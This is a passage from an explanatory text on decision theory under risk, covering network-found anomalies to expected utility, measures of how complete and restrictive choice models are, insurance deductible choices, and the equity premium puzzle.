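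In other problems, the mixture model combines two utility functions, only one of which shows loss aversion, and two weighting functions, one of which is linear. The weight on each function depends on the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles. Loss aversion and probability weighting are therefore strong in some problems and almost absent in others, a pattern that a single λ and a single w cannot reproduce.

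### Using a network to find anomalies

A network can predict choices accurately without making clear what it has learned. Mullainathan and Rambachan trained one on the same collection and used it to search for new counterexamples to expected utility, like the one Allais devised by hand. In one of their algorithms, one part proposes choice problems and a competing part looks for an increasing utility function that fits the network's predictions for them. If none fits, the problems form an anomaly.

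For lotteries with two outcomes the search produced 881 anomalies. In 753 of them the network simply predicts that people will choose a dominated lottery. Another 56 come from mixing each lottery with its own worst or its own best payoff. They include a generalisation of the common ratio effect, which the algorithms found without being told about it. The remaining 72 belong to a new category, the strict dominance effect. An example that the algorithm generated from a simulated person shows how it works:

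| | Riskier option | Safer option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 22% chance of $6.71, 78% chance of $8.98 | $7.17 for sure |
| Second choice | 49% chance of $6.71, 51% chance of $8.98 | 45% chance of $7.17, 55% chance of $8.04 |

The simulated person takes the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, although the safer option has become better and the riskier one worse. Mullainathan and Rambachan present this as a violation of expected utility, but it also violates any theory in which people respect dominance and rank lotteries without cycles. The new safer option dominates the old one, which the person preferred to the old riskier option, and the old riskier option dominates the new one. A person who follows such a theory must therefore take the safer option again. The 72 anomalies of this kind, like the 753 simple violations of dominance, count against every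 probabilistically sophisticated model.

Mullainathan and Rambachan tested 30 of the two-outcome anomalies on 524 people, who could win real money. On average, 11.4% of people showed the generalised common ratio effect and 8.5% showed the strict dominance effect. By comparison, the median rate in earlier experiments on Allais's choices with real payments was 13.7%.

Random mistakes could explain some of these results. An expected utility maximiser would need to make mistakes in about 8% of choices to produce the typical result for the first effect, and in about 14% for the second. Carbone and Hey's subjects contradicted themselves about 12% of the time on repeated questions, which suggests that they made mistakes in about 6% of choices. The first effect therefore needs only slightly more error than their experiment suggests, while the second needs about twice as much.

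### How much of the predictable variation a model captures

Even a perfect theory of lotteries could not predict every answer, because different people value the same lottery differently. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model with the best prediction possible from the same information. A model's completeness is

(error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − smallest achievable error).

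If many people value each lottery, their average answer is close to the best prediction for that lottery. By this measure, cumulative prospect theory was 95% complete for valuations of two-outcome lotteries.

High completeness is less impressive if the model could have fitted any data. To measure a model's restrictiveness, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, simulated random valuations, subject only to stochastic dominance, and fitted the model to them. Restrictiveness is the model's average error on these data divided by a naive rule's error. It is zero if the model can match every simulated pattern and one if it does no better than the naive rule.

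*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) reports a restrictiveness of only 0.12 for cumulative prospect theory with a power function for value and Goldstein and Einhorn's two-parameter weighting formula. Fixing the height parameter δ at 1 raises restrictiveness to 0.58 and leaves completeness almost unchanged, so the simpler version fits real valuations well but most simulated ones poorly. This makes it better evidence for inverse-S weighting than the two-parameter version.

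For two-outcome lotteries, Gul's model is the special case with g = 1 and δ = 1/(1 + β). It has one more parameter than a version with linear utility in which only g varies, but it does worse on both measures.

Researchers usually choose the parameters after seeing the data. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) also scored models with parameters drawn at random from the range that earlier studies suggest. The lottery valuations came from 179 people in Zurich, and the naive rule valued each lottery at the midpoint between its two prizes.

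| Model | Gains, fitted | Gains, earlier estimates | Losses, fitted | Losses, earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 97% | 64% | 98% | −29% |
| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% | 87% | −204% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% | 59% | −51% |

A negative figure means that the model predicted worse than the midpoint. Expected value, which has no parameters to estimate, is 49% complete for gains. Averaged over gains and losses, it predicts better than any of the three models with earlier estimates. The predictions for losses fail mainly because the exponent that fits the data is about 1.4, which makes the value function concave for losses instead of convex. Most of this result comes from two lotteries with very large losses. Random draws also lower a model's score when earlier studies disagree about its parameters, so the scores depend on the state of the evidence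 as well as on the model.

The 97% completeness figure applies to average answers. Individuals differ so much that predicting the average answer for each lottery still leaves 46% of the midpoint rule's squared error. Einsiedler therefore also tested how well each model could match the full distribution of answers to the gain lotteries if each person had their own parameters. With the best-fitting mixture of people, cumulative prospect theory was 89% complete, disappointment aversion 53% and expected utility 19%.

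These valuations, like most of the 1992 data, concern only two-outcome lotteries, so a betweenness model such as Nehring's would fit them equally well.

### Insurance deductibles

Insurance records show how people choose when hundreds of dollars of their own money are at stake. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Levon Barseghyan, Francesca Molinari, Ted O'Donoghue and Joshua Teitelbaum, 2013) studied 4,170 American households. Each household had chosen a deductible, the part of a claim it pays itself, for collisions, for other damage to a car, and for damage to a home. The economists knew the prices each household faced and estimated its probability of a claim from insurance records.

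Take a household with wealth W and claim probability μ. A policy with premium P and deductible D is worth

[1 − Ω(μ)] u(W − P) + Ω(μ) u(W − P − D),

where Ω(μ) is the weight on having a claim. Under expected utility, Ω(μ) = μ. The curvature of u matters more for large deductibles than for small ones, while Ω applies to all of them equally. Choices from menus with several deductibles and varying prices can therefore separate the two.

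The estimated weights were far above the probabilities. A 5% risk had a weight of about 11%. With linear utility, a household would pay up to $55 to reduce its deductible from $1,000 to $500, although the lower deductible saves it only $25 on average.

Disappointment aversion and Kőszegi and Rabin's loss aversion also raise the weight on a claim. In Gul's model the odds of a claim are multiplied by 1 + β, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's model Ω(μ) = μ + (λ − 1)μ(1 − μ). We can calculate the β or λ that each estimated weight would require:

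| Claim probability | Estimated weight | Required β | Required λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 11% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Neither parameter stays constant, so neither model can explain the weights alone. Barseghyan and his co-authors conclude that probability weighting plays a key role.

The data also cannot be used to measure loss aversion separately, because they identify only the total weight Ω, and many combinations of probability weighting and loss aversion produce the same total. At a 5% risk, for example, a household could weight the claim at 11% and have no loss aversion, or weight it at 7.5% and have a λ of 1.5. With a fixed reference point, the effect of loss aversion depends on what the household regards as a loss. If it regards both the premium and the deductible as losses, λ cancels out, but if it regards only the deductible as a loss, a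 higher λ works much like a higher probability weight.

A household that mistakenly believes its 5% risk is 11% would make the same choices. A companion article shows that field data can separate weighting from such mistakes if the options have more than two outcomes and the ranking of those outcomes differs between options. Choices of a single deductible do not meet these conditions. They also involve only small probabilities, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the weighting function.

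### The equity premium

In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott reported that American shares had returned about six percentage points a year more than safe short-term debt between 1889 and 1978. Annual consumption growth had a standard deviation of about 3.6%, which was too little variation for expected utility to explain this gap with plausible risk aversion.

First-order risk aversion, under which the premium for a small risk is proportional to its size, seemed a promising solution. Suppose shares are a claim on the economy's consumption, which is equally likely to end the year 3.6% above or below its trend. An expected utility maximiser would require an extra return of about 1.2 percentage points to hold the shares if their relative risk aversion (the Arrow–Pratt ratio multiplied by consumption) were 10, which many economists consider too high. Someone with linear utility and β = 1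 would require about the same extra return.

This example also shows the limits of the solution. However large β is, the person with linear utility would require at most 3.6 points, because shares never fall further than that below their trend.

In 1990, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin put preferences with first-order risk aversion into a model like Mehra and Prescott's. These preferences also separated attitudes to risk from willingness to shift consumption over time. Under expected utility, the curvature of u governs both. A strongly curved u makes people in a growing economy want to borrow against their higher future income, which pushes interest rates far above those observed. Epstein and Zin obtained a low interest rate and an equity premium of roughly two percentage points, about a third of the premium in the data.

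Later models came closer by changing which outcomes count as disappointing. In 2010 Bryan Routledge and Zin proposed that an outcome disappoints only if it falls below a set fraction of the lottery's certainty equivalent. Disappointment then becomes more likely in recessions, which makes people more averse to risk and increases both the premium and the swings in share prices. In 2011 Marco Bonomo and co-authors added slow changes in the volatility of consumption, and matched the low interest rate, the premium and several other features of share prices.

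Cumulative prospect theory offers another explanation. In 1995 Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler calculated that an investor with the 1992 parameters would find shares and bonds equally attractive if they evaluated their portfolio about once a year. Shares lose money in many single years but in few long periods, so an investor who evaluated their portfolio less often would prefer shares.

Average returns are not enough to identify which of these explanations is right. Fear of disappointment, extra weight on bad outcomes and an exaggerated belief in crashes can all produce the same premium. So can expected utility, if investors reasonably fear rare disasters that did not happen during the period studied. Because background risk weakens first-order risk aversion, the first-order explanations work best if consumption is the only risk that matters, or if people judge their shares separately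 from everything else.
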